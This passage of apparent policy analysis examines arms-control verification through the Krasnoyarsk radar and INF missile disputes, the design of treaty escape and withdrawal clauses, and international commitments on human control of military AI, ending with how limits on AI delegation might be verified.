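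If Kamchatka was a new range, the Soviet Union needed American agreement to use it. Soviet officials replied that a range with radars had existed there when the treaty was signed, and the Americans knew that an older anti-missile radar had stood on the site. The Soviet Union kept its radar, and the two sides agreed that Kamchatka and Sary Shagan, in Kazakhstan, were the only Soviet ranges of this kind. They also clarified how either side could establish another. Compromise was easy because the Americans did not think the radar's location was strategically significant.

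The commission failed to settle a dispute over a much larger radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because radars placed elsewhere could help guide a nationwide missile defence. The Krasnoyarsk radar, which American intelligence detected in July 1983, was more than 700 kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across 4,600 kilometres of Soviet territory.

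This looked like a clear breach of an exact rule, but the treaty also permitted large radars anywhere for tracking objects in space, and Soviet officials claimed that this was the radar's purpose. When the American commissioner, Richard Ellis, asked his Soviet counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to stop construction, Starodubov refused and called the charge "groundless", according to The Washington Times' *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*. The Americans answered that the radar pointed at the horizon, which suited early warning, and that other Soviet radars were better placed to track satellites.

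The argument went on for more than five years. By 1988 the American government had little use for the commission. In its instructions, the government described a second session that year as unnecessary and told its delegation to a review of the treaty to avoid technical discussion. The review ended with the Soviet side still refusing to dismantle the radar. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reported that the United States declared new nuclear arms agreements impossible until the radar was gone.

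Soviet officials had already conceded in private that the radar was in the wrong place, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. In September 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told his American counterpart, James Baker, that it was an early-warning radar and had been built there for convenience and to save money. Arms Control Wonk (2019) attributes the change to Mikhail Gorbachev's wish for a treaty on strategic forces. The following month Shevardnadze told the Soviet parliament that the radar was "an open violation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

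The rule on location was precise, but the exemption for space tracking depended on a radar's purpose. In the State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Nuclear and Space Talks in Geneva*, American negotiators concluded that the failure to agree on criteria in 1972 had given the Soviets their "cover story". Better criteria would probably have made the violation harder to defend, but might not have prevented it, since the Soviet leadership knew the rule and chose the cheaper site anyway. Pressure from outside the commission eventually gave the Soviets more reason to tear the radar down than to keep it.

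### The dispute over the 9M729

The INF Treaty's central limit banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and the treaty defined "range". For a cruise missile, it meant the greatest distance the missile could fly in its standard design before running out of fuel.

In July 2014 the United States announced that Russia had tested a cruise missile with a banned range. It later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could fly no further than 480 kilometres. Both governments accepted that a range of 500 kilometres or more would be a violation, so they disagreed only about the facts.

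Dan Coats, the US director of national intelligence, said in November 2018 that Russia had first tested the missile from a fixed launcher to distances well over 500 kilometres, and then from a mobile launcher to less than 500. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed test launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. Coats said Russia had combined the two sets of tests to develop a banned missile for mobile launchers while making it look permitted.

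The two sides had few ways to settle the dispute. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as planned. Its consultative body, the Special Verification Commission, discussed the missile in 2016 and 2017 without resolving it. American officials did not want to reveal how they had tracked the tests. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign officers, but the Americans stayed away, arguing that inspecting a missile on display would not reveal its range. Russia also made accusations, including that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles.

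NATO members backed the American finding, and the Dutch government said it had confirmed the violation independently. So the evidence against Russia seems strong, although the test data were never published. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty ended that August.

An impartial inspector with the right to examine the missile and the test records could probably have established its range, but that might not have saved the treaty. According to Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died*, Russia's defence minister had sounded out his American counterpart about a possible Russian withdrawal as early as 2005. Some American officials also wanted to be free to match China, which had many missiles of this kind and was not a party to the treaty.

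### Do third parties help?

*Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* (Lippert, 2025) provides the best comparison of agreements with and without outside bodies. Lippert collected 19 agreements, or groups of similar agreements, that have limited conventional forces in Europe since 1918. He scored how much each delegated to third parties, giving up to one point for each of nine features, such as independent staff, the right to inspect, the power to enforce and the involvement of outside states. He then rated each agreement as successful, partly successful or failed, mainly by whether the parties later fought over its subject and how long it lasted.

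Lippert expected agreements with more third-party delegation to do better, but the link was weak. The total score accounts for about 12 per cent of the variation in success, a correlation of about 0.35. Without the Minsk agreements on eastern Ukraine, which scored 6.5 points and failed, the share rises to about 27 per cent.

The involvement of outside states or an international organisation had a clearer relationship with success.

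| | Successful | Partly successful | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party state involved | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| No third-party state | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| International organisation involved | 7 | 2 | 1 |
| No international organisation | 2 | 4 | 3 |

Lippert suggests that cheating does more diplomatic damage when outsiders are involved, because the violator harms its relations with them as well as with its rival. Outsiders can also supply neutral information and help resolve disputes.

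These figures are weaker evidence about neutral interpreters than they seem. Lippert counts an outside state as involved even if it only signed the agreement, and signing alone gives it no authority to rule on anything. Three of the eight successes with outside involvement demilitarised particular places, such as the Åland Islands in the Baltic, and he notes that these agreements were not primarily between rivals. Outsiders may also prefer to join agreements that already look likely to last. With 19 cases and nine features, some patterns could easily arise by chance.

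The data provide almost no test of whether strong third-party delegation works for great powers, because rivals of this kind did not try it. The naval treaties between the world wars, the INF Treaty and the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) all scored 0.25 points or less. Lippert also left out almost all nuclear agreements, partly because agreements with only two parties have little need for an outside body.

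### Changing a term without loosening it

An agreement can keep a term exact and still include a procedure for changing it or withdrawing from it. Unlike a vague term, which makes the current obligation uncertain, such a procedure leaves the obligation clear until a state openly uses it, so the other side knows when the situation has changed. Helfer compares these procedures to insurance policies in *Flexibility in International Agreements*.

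| Procedure | What it insures against | How a rival can abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed duration | Being stuck with terms that have become a bad deal | Refusing to renew without new concessions |
| Renegotiation | A change in power, costs or technology | Reopening terms that were fairly settled |
| Escape clause | A temporary emergency | Inventing or prolonging an emergency |
| Withdrawal with notice | A lasting threat to vital interests | Preparing a breakout and then leaving legally |
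| Simplified amendment | Lists and technical details going out of date | Blocking updates, or changing substance without proper approval |

Many treaties run for a fixed period. Koremenos found an end date in more than 80 per cent of the economic agreements in her sample and just over half of the environmental ones. She links these end dates to uncertainty about the future. Governments that do not know who will benefit most from an agreement in ten years may refuse to sign a permanent one but accept a trial period.

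A short duration means frequent bargaining, while a long one means living with outdated terms. Suppose each renegotiation costs K, and the yearly loss from outdated terms starts at zero and grows by v each year. With a duration of T years, the average yearly cost is

K/T + vT/2

This is lowest when T = √(2K/v). If K is 50 and v is 1, the best duration is ten years, and it falls to five if conditions change four times as fast. Fearon's bargaining argument also supports short agreements.

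In the repeated game, however, a known final year weakens restraint, because neither side can later punish cheating in that year. If both sides expect cheating in the last year, they have less reason to hold back in the year before, and so on back to the start. The chance of an extension reduces this problem. New START had an initial term of ten years and allowed one extension of up to five. The two governments agreed to the extension in early 2021, two days before the treaty would have expired, but the text provided for no second extension.

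Escape clauses let a state temporarily suspend an obligation without leaving the agreement. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled these clauses for trade in 2001. According to Helfer, they argued that states should be able to use the clauses but must bear some burden for doing so, such as compensating the other side.

In the earlier arms game, for example, a state gains 2 in an ordinary year by cheating on a rival that keeps the limit. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future value of the agreement is 18, so the state complies. But if an occasional crisis raises the gain from cheating to 30 and there is no escape clause, the state will break the agreement and both sides will return to arming.

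An escape clause can save the agreement if the price of using it is between 2 and 18. The state then complies in ordinary years and pays to escape in a crisis. If the price were below 2, the state would escape every year, and if it were above 18, the state would rather destroy the agreement than pay. (This sketch ignores the effect of future escapes on the agreement's value.) Setting a price also removes some of the need for a court, because nobody has to judge whether the crisis is real. In a related result, Maggi finds that trade damages should never be high enough to compensate the injured exporter in full.

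Practice has not followed the theory closely. Governments used the main escape clause in the world trade rules 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but compensation and retaliation became rare. Governments came to rely instead on proving that their circumstances met the conditions for an exception, and the World Trade Organization's dispute body could review their claims. Rivals without a court would need a penalty for using an escape clause, and that penalty would have to work without outside enforcement.

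The London naval treaty of 1930 let a party exceed its limits if it thought that new ships built by an outside power threatened its security. It first had to notify the other parties and give its reasons, and they could then increase their own fleets in proportion. A state that invented a threat would therefore gain little, but one country's real emergency could also raise everyone's limits.

Withdrawal is more drastic but is a normal part of treaty practice. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, though they involved only 191 of the 5,416 agreements he examined. Most withdrawal clauses require six or twelve months' notice but no explanation, though arms control treaties often require one.

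A notice period protects the other side only if that side can respond in time. North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires three months' notice, but suspended the decision a day before it would have taken effect. When it revived the decision in 2003, it claimed that it owed only one more day of notice. States can also use threats to leave as a bargaining tool. The United States left two UN agencies in the 1970s and 1980s and rejoined after their members had changed their behaviour.

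Simplified amendment works best for details that both sides want to keep current, like the chemical weapons schedules. The CFE Treaty, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, let governments add new models of equipment to its existing categories, but they could not change its geographic zones in this way. The zones reflected a Europe divided between NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact, which dissolved in 1991. The parties signed an adapted treaty in 1999, but NATO members would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova, and it never entered into force. Russia suspended its participation in the original treaty in 2007 and withdrew in 2023.

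## What have states agreed about human control of AI decisions?

The parties to the CFE Treaty at least had a text to adapt. The latest understanding between the United States and China on military AI has no published text. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, described the understanding in a television interview. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes three versions of the limit from that interview:

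- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

Bessent said "SI", for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The understanding is separate from the declaration on nuclear risks that the two presidents issued with Vladimir Putin the same day.

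China described the outcome differently, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That phrase covers civilian as well as military AI, and it refers to control rather than involvement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks included the point about military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that, nine days after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

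### Any decision or only a major one

Bessent's first version sets a much stricter limit than the other two. Phalanx, a gun the US Navy has used since 1980, can detect an incoming missile and fire at it automatically, because a crew may have only seconds to respond. If firing at a missile is a military decision and the gun's software counts as AI, the first version requires a sailor to take part each time, unless switching the gun to automatic mode beforehand is enough. Taken literally, this version might have put the United States in breach on the day of the agreement. The other two versions probably allow the gun, since shooting down one missile is unlikely to count as a major action.

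The second and third versions also differ from each other, because the third concerns only the launch of an operation. If a general ordered an offensive and AI systems then chose every target, a human would have been involved in the launch, but the systems might still have been "autonomous" during a major action.

None of the versions specifies what the person has to do. Suppose an AI system proposes 200 targets and one officer approves them all within an hour, an average of 18 seconds each. The officer is involved, but people could disagree about whether the officer controls the attack.

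A dispute could follow the same course as the one over "heavy" missiles. If Chinese drones sank a patrol boat that no operator had selected, Washington could cite the phrase "any military decisions". Beijing could reply that sinking one patrol boat is not a major operation, or that an officer launched the drones and so kept them under human control. The Americans at least stated their definition of "heavy" formally on the day of signing, but Bessent gave his versions to a television channel.

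### The decision to use nuclear weapons

Xi and Joe Biden had agreed on a narrower point in Lima on 16 November 2024, when they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The political statement had no legal force, but both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting.

| | Lima, 2024 | Shenzhen, "any military decisions" | Shenzhen, "major military actions" |
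|---|---|---|---|
| Decision covered | Using nuclear weapons | Every military decision that AI makes | Only major actions |
| Required human role | Control | Involvement | Enough that the system is not autonomous |
| A clear breach | An AI system launches a nuclear weapon that nobody decided to use | An AI system makes a military decision in which nobody took part | An AI system starts a large attack by itself |
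| Main uncertainty | How far AI may shape the decision | What counts as a decision, and as involvement | What counts as major |

The Lima statement is fairly precise about the decision it covers. Governments seldom disagree about what a nuclear weapon is or whether someone has used one, so the statement sets the kind of conspicuous line that Schelling thought rivals could recognise. The statement is much less precise about control. If an AI system warned a president of an incoming attack, recommended a response and allowed three minutes to accept it, the president would still make the decision, but almost entirely on the system's advice.

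American policy already went further. The 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review* promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. "Informing" would plausibly cover the warning system in this example, whereas the Lima statement mentions only the decision itself.

Other states have tried to broaden the commitment through the United Nations. In November 2025 the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The resolution called for human control and oversight of these systems. The United States and Russia voted against it. The United States had accepted the principle in its own policy and in Lima, so it probably voted no because it did not want other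 states to define the principle or apply it to whole command systems.

### What three governments mean by human control

For weapons in general, the three largest military powers interpret human control in ways that permit most of what they are likely to build.

The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, last revised in 2023, defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for UN talks, the United States explained that "appropriate" was deliberately flexible because the right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The directive is more exact about procedure, requiring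 senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the armed forces receive them.

China submitted its position to the same talks in 2018 and developed it in a second paper in 2022. The later paper separates acceptable autonomous weapons from unacceptable ones, and gives the unacceptable kind five basic features:

- it is lethal
- it operates without human intervention or control throughout its task
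- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets
- it learns from its surroundings and may develop abilities beyond what people expect

On the most natural reading, a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. Hardly any army would want such a weapon, because it would endanger its own side too. Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, as long as people can suspend them at any time and use them in line with the laws of war.

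Russia accepts that human control is important but rejects a common definition. At a UN meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate said human control is important for complying with the laws of war but that states should decide its "specific forms and methods", according to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The delegate also saw no convincing case for new restrictions or prohibitions.

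A hypothetical drone shows how much these readings allow. An officer sends it to search 400 square kilometres for six hours and attack any tank it recognises. Nobody approves the individual attacks, but an operator can recall the drone by radio.

| Reading | Would it allow the drone? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| US directive | Probably | Reviewers could find that choosing the area, duration and type of target is appropriate judgment |
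| China's 2022 paper | Yes | An operator can recall the drone, and it attacks only tanks |
| Russia's position | Yes, if its owner approves | Each state decides what form control takes |
| Shenzhen, "any military decisions" | Unclear | Launching the drone may or may not count as involvement in each attack |
| Shenzhen, "major military actions" | Yes | Destroying a few tanks is not a major action |
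| Lima statement | Not covered | The drone carries no nuclear weapon |

If the enemy jams the radio, the operator can no longer recall the drone, which gives it one more of the five features on China's list. The drone is still not "unacceptable", because it attacks only tanks, but it is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. The Chinese paper does not make clear how to treat weapons that fit neither category, which would include many drones designed to keep fighting when they lose contact.

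Sending a thousand of these drones at once would matter more under the American-Chinese terms than under the national ones, because the attack might then count as "major" even though each drone would work as before.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

States have made their most detailed attempt to define human control under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of a possible agreement on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but did not decide whether it would be binding.

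The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), the group's negotiating draft, used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Context-appropriate" is about as flexible as the American "appropriate". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, moved the phrase from a part on existing law to a part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The move mattered because the phrase could then add to states' existing duties, when before it might only have restated them.

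By July 2026 the draft was more specific. It required human judgement and control and set out four practical measures for carrying this out, according to the *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Other paragraphs required weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The ICRC urged governments to keep this detail.

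However, the draft had already dropped an earlier restriction that limited autonomous weapons to targets that are military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This restriction would exclude a bus carrying soldiers, because it may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon strikes. The ICRC wanted to restore the restriction and to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The hypothetical drone would comply with both proposals as long as it hunted tanks, but not if its owner reprogrammed it to hunt soldiers.

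### The last day of the expert group

The group finished its report on 4 September 2026, the last day of its mandate. *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), an article for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarises a *Washington Post* investigation published that day. American and Russian diplomats reportedly had several safeguards deleted in a closed meeting. These included requirements for weapons to operate predictably and reliably, for states to consider ethics when using them, and for people to review AI-identified targets before an attack. The two countries each brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations struggled to keep up with the changes.

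China has an interest in publicising this story, but IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) reports the same main points, citing the *Post*. According to the United Nations transcript, Austria's delegate also complained the following week, without naming countries, that "a few delegations" had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

The requirement to review targets would have affected the hypothetical drone most. It could still have searched for tanks by itself, but a person would have had to check each one before the drone attacked. Without that requirement, the drone's owner can argue that the officer exercised enough control by choosing the area, duration and type of target.

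The United States was removing from the UN text some of what its own directive required. According to 谭, several deleted passages resembled provisions of the directive, including one on using human judgment to check autonomous weapons. Gerald Ford had made a similar choice on tear gas, restricting its use only as national policy, which a government can change without other states' consent. In June 2026 Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, but the government had not published a new version by late September.

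Delegates also argued about word order. "Human judgement and control" became "control and human judgment", in which "human" describes only the judgment, so a state might claim that a machine could exercise the control. Greece preferred the original but accepted the change because the text made clear that people exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript from the same session.

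Türkiye joined the consensus but recorded its own interpretation. According to the United Nations transcript of the final afternoon, it understood the references to control and human judgment as adding nothing to existing law, and as not requiring "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. Like the American statement on "heavy" missiles, this interpretation does not bind other states. But if many states made similar statements, little of the common standard would remain.

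The group did make its definition of an autonomous weapon clearer. Before the group adopted its report by consensus, the chair recorded that the definition depended on what a system "is capable of" doing, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or primary function. A government therefore cannot exempt a weapon by claiming it was designed for something else, as Soviet officials did with the Krasnoyarsk radar. The chair also distinguished two ways of choosing targets. The definition may exclude a missile that officers send to attack a particular enemy formation they have identified, but it covers a system that is given only a category, such as tanks, and chooses which ones to attack. The hypothetical drone is thus clearly an autonomous weapon, although it is much less clear what its owner must do to control it.

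According to the chair's summary, the final report still requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the laws of war, and describes how people should exercise them. It also requires that people can understand a weapon's use and likely effects in different circumstances, which seems to be what remains of the passage on predictability. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) concluded that the report did not reflect all the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. That seems fair, since the definition and the requirement of control both survived, although the requirement lost some detail.

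### "Negotiate" becomes "elaborate"

The parties to the CCW met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating a set of rules. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that, early in the week, a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.

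The wording then weakened in stages. "Protocol", which in the CCW means a binding agreement, became "framework protocol" and then "protocol" again. The next version called for an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and the presumption was later dropped. At about two on Saturday morning, delegates saw a text with a proposal to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and by half past three the text contained neither.

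| Phrase | Who opposed it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Predictable" and "reliable" operation | United States and Russia | Deleted in September |
| Human review of targets before an attack | United States and Russia | Deleted in September |
| Ethical considerations | United States and Russia | Deleted in September |
| Legally binding "protocol" | Mainly Russia and the United States | "Instrument", with its legal status undecided |
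| "Negotiate" | Russia | "Elaborate" |
| "Prohibitions and restrictions" | Russia | Deleted in November |

The parties agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028. Lex International, a group that campaigns for stronger international law, published Løvold's account, but the account's main points match the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty.

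"Negotiate" and "elaborate" differ mainly in what they oblige states to do. A state that has agreed to negotiate prohibitions cannot easily argue later that the talks should produce none, though neither verb changes what human control means. Russia did not need to settle that meaning as long as it could keep the result from binding anyone.

China was less prominent in these disputes. In September it gave a short statement welcoming the report and supporting a "mutually acceptable" next step. It had little reason to object, since very few weapons counted as unacceptable under its own reading and other states were already resisting stronger rules.

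### Commitments beyond weapons

Some broader agreements on AI also include commitments to human oversight, but they place few limits on rivals. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, is a treaty that legally binds the states that ratify it. They must ensure "adequate" transparency and oversight, adapted to the context and the risk. But the convention excludes national defence and does not require states to apply it to activities that protect their national security. Governments can choose whether to apply its principles to private companies or take other suitable measures. The parties discuss compliance among themselves, without a court. Neither China nor Russia helped to draft the convention.

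The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 has no legal force. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common risk limits. A company that skipped a test could say that testing was not appropriate, and the text gives nobody authority to overrule it. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

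In February 2023 the United States published a declaration on responsible military use of AI for other governments to support. Its first version included a promise to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear weapons. The version governments endorsed in November left out that promise. More than 50 states joined, but not China or Russia.

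The ratings below use the three scales from the earlier table of treaties, with a "medium" rating added for texts that define part of what they cover.

| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Third-party delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI (2026) | Low | Low | Low |
| Lima statement on nuclear weapons (2024) | Low | Medium | Low |
| UN resolution on AI in nuclear command (2025) | Low | Low | Low |
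| CCW expert group's elements (2026) | Low | Medium | Low |
| US-led declaration on military AI (2023) | Low | Low | Low |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | High | Low | Low |
| Paris Call (2026) | Low | Low | Low |

Only the Council of Europe convention is rated high on obligation, and it leaves out defence. None of the instruments authorizes an outside body to decide what human control requires. The Lima statement and the expert group's elements are the most precise, because the statement names a single decision and the elements carefully define the weapons they cover.

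### Can broad phrases become sharper?

Supporters of broad phrases can argue that governments need somewhere to start. Nobody knows how armed forces will use AI in ten years, and an exact rule written now might cover the wrong systems. A vague promise also gives officials a reason to keep meeting. If leaders repeat it often enough, a government that openly gave a machine control of its nuclear weapons would have to explain why it was ignoring its own promise. The ozone agreements started with general promises in 1985 and added detailed rules two years later.

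The Lima statement is good evidence that the same can happen between rivals on AI, because a general promise to talk led within a year to a limit on a particular decision. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed only that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI. Officials met in Geneva in May 2024. That month Paul Dean, a State Department official, urged China and Russia to match the commitments of the United States, Britain and France to keep people in control of nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made the Lima statement six months later.

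The Shenzhen understanding covers many more decisions than the Lima statement, but its terms are less exact and it has no agreed text. The two governments might still agree on a list of "major military actions", as the United States and the Soviet Union eventually agreed on a definition of "heavy", though only after the Soviet Union had deployed its new missiles.

In 2019 the parties to the CCW endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which was that people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons. By July 2026 the CCW's expert group had developed this principle into a draft that defined autonomous weapons, required human judgement and control, and set out four measures for applying that requirement. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. A year later more than 70 supported it as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated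 Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

Most of that work survived the last day in September, but the deletions show the limits of starting with a broad phrase and adding detail later. The phrase attracted support and gained detail for seven years, until the detail threatened to constrain the states developing the weapons. The nuclear commitment was easier to make specific because neither Biden nor Xi is likely to have wanted a machine to decide on nuclear war. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom would expect this pattern, since the Lima statement required almost nothing of either government, while human review of every target would have ruled out weapons that some states want.

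## Can a limit on AI delegation be written so that a rival can check it?

Even if the UN expert group had kept its requirement for a person to review every target that an AI system identifies, a rival would have struggled to check whether the owner of the hypothetical tank-hunting drone complied. A strike looks the same from a satellite whether an officer considered it for ten minutes, approved it without reading, or never saw it.

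The INF Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper argues that AI systems have no equivalent. AI delegation depends on software, which an owner can change in minutes, and on working habits, which can change unintentionally. It also occurs throughout the economy, including in courts and recruitment firms. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, it is hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which puts it in their dead zone.

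### Approval without a decision

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes three positions that designers of AI systems distinguish for a human overseer. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" monitors the system and steps in when something looks wrong, and someone "over the loop" sets goals and reviews overall results. A treaty could require one of these positions, but even someone who approves each decision may still decide very little.

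Part of the reason is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues in which flight crews followed an automated recommendation they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when the automation was present. In Kentucky, judges adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back towards their old practice. The human share of a decision can therefore rise or fall while the rules and the software stay the same. A government may not know how much its own officers decide, and in that case a rival can hardly verify it.

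### Five candidate terms

A drafter can still try to limit something that is close to the decision and leaves evidence. The table compares five such terms by whether they are exact, whether a rival can observe compliance, how a state would evade them, and how quickly they would go out of date.

| Term | Exact? | Can a rival observe it? | Easiest evasion | Ageing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI in one named decision | Mostly | Only a blatant breach | Let AI shape the advice | Slow |
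| A recorded human authorisation for each decision | Yes | Only with access to the records | Approve everything | Fast, as decisions multiply |
| A minimum review time, or a maximum number of decisions per reviewer | Yes | Partly, if it can count staff and decisions | Approve in batches | Fast, as decisions multiply |
| A physical separation between the AI system and the equipment it would control | Yes, for fixed equipment | During an inspection | Reconnect them afterwards | Slow for silos, fast for drones |
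| A ceiling on computing power | Yes | Partly, even from outside | Train more efficiently | A few years at most |

The Lima statement on nuclear weapons is close to the first term. A stricter version might forbid AI systems from ordering a nuclear launch. Both governments would know which decision it covered, even in twenty years. But neither could check that the other was complying, and might discover a breach only once a missile was in the air. Like the Lima statement, the ban would let AI systems shape the advice a president receives. Extending the ban to advice would close this gap, but the two sides would have to agree on which warning software counted as AI.

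The second term would require the state to record, for each decision, who authorised it, when, and what information that person saw. Companies already face similar questions. For example, the European Union's AI Act classes a system that uses a language model to rank job applicants as high-risk, and provides for human overseers who can disregard or reverse its output. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the act's requirements into a checklist that covers how the firm logs overrides and whether more than one person oversees each case.

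A regulator can demand those logs and question the recruiters, but a rival government has no such power over an army. States have shared sensitive records before. START I required each side to hand over data from its missile tests, which showed how the missiles had flown. An authorisation record is weaker evidence because it shows only that somebody with an officer's password pressed a button.

Better hardware could make the records harder to forge. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe devices that would monitor AI chips and that rival states could both trust. Each side could build its own processor into the device, which would lock if the two processors disagreed. They also suggest testing one in every thousand finished devices, chosen at random. If someone slipped 1,000 tampered devices into production, the tests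 would have a 63 per cent chance of catching at least one. A similar device might sign authorisation records, but even an unforgeable signature would not show that the officer had thought about the target.

A physical separation requirement would limit equipment instead of behaviour. An AI system could recommend a missile launch, but no cable or radio link would connect it to the launcher, and a person would have to act on the recommendation, for example by turning a key. An inspector could trace the cables in a launch control centre, if its owner accepted the risk of espionage. Unlike a silo, which takes months to build, a cable can be connected in minutes, so the inspection would give little assurance about the following week unless the inspector left seals or cameras in place. The term would suit a small number of large, fixed weapons. It would not work for the tank-hunting drone, because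 the software that recognises a tank and the mechanism that fires on it are in the same aircraft.

### Twenty-five reviewers or one

The third term lets a rival check compliance by counting officers and strikes. Suppose an AI system at a military headquarters proposes 1,200 targets a day. At 20 seconds per target, one officer can approve them all in under seven hours. If a treaty required ten minutes per target, an officer could make only 48 decisions in an eight-hour shift, and approving all 1,200 would take 25 officers. A rival that learned the headquarters had only five officers would know they could lawfully approve no more than 240 targets a day. If it then counted 1,200 strikes in a day, it would have good evidence of a breach without needing to know what any officer was thinking.

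The owner's best reply would be to count the approval of a whole list of targets as one decision. If each list held 50 targets, 1,200 targets would require only 24 decisions, which one officer could make in four hours at ten minutes each. Each target would then get only 12 seconds. Drafters could prevent this by counting every target separately, but they could not stop an officer from opening a file, waiting ten minutes and approving it unread. The term would also become harder to comply with as AI systems improved. A system that proposed 12,000 targets a day would need 250 officers, and the army would be under growing pressure to cheat or withdraw.

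The share of recommendations that reviewers reject might seem a better test of whether they are making the decisions themselves. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, gives a civilian example. American courts use a scoring tool, the Public Safety Assessment, to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. In one experiment, judges who saw its recommendations followed them 70 per cent of the time. The review also covers studies from 2025 that found people often overrode AI recommendations.

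If judges depart from a tool in 30 per cent of cases, they are probably making real decisions. But their agreement with it in the other 70 per cent does not show how far they deferred to it, because they might have reached many of the same decisions alone. In one laboratory study in the same review, people changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The judges also used a simple scoring tool in court, so their override rate is a poor guide to what officers would do in combat.

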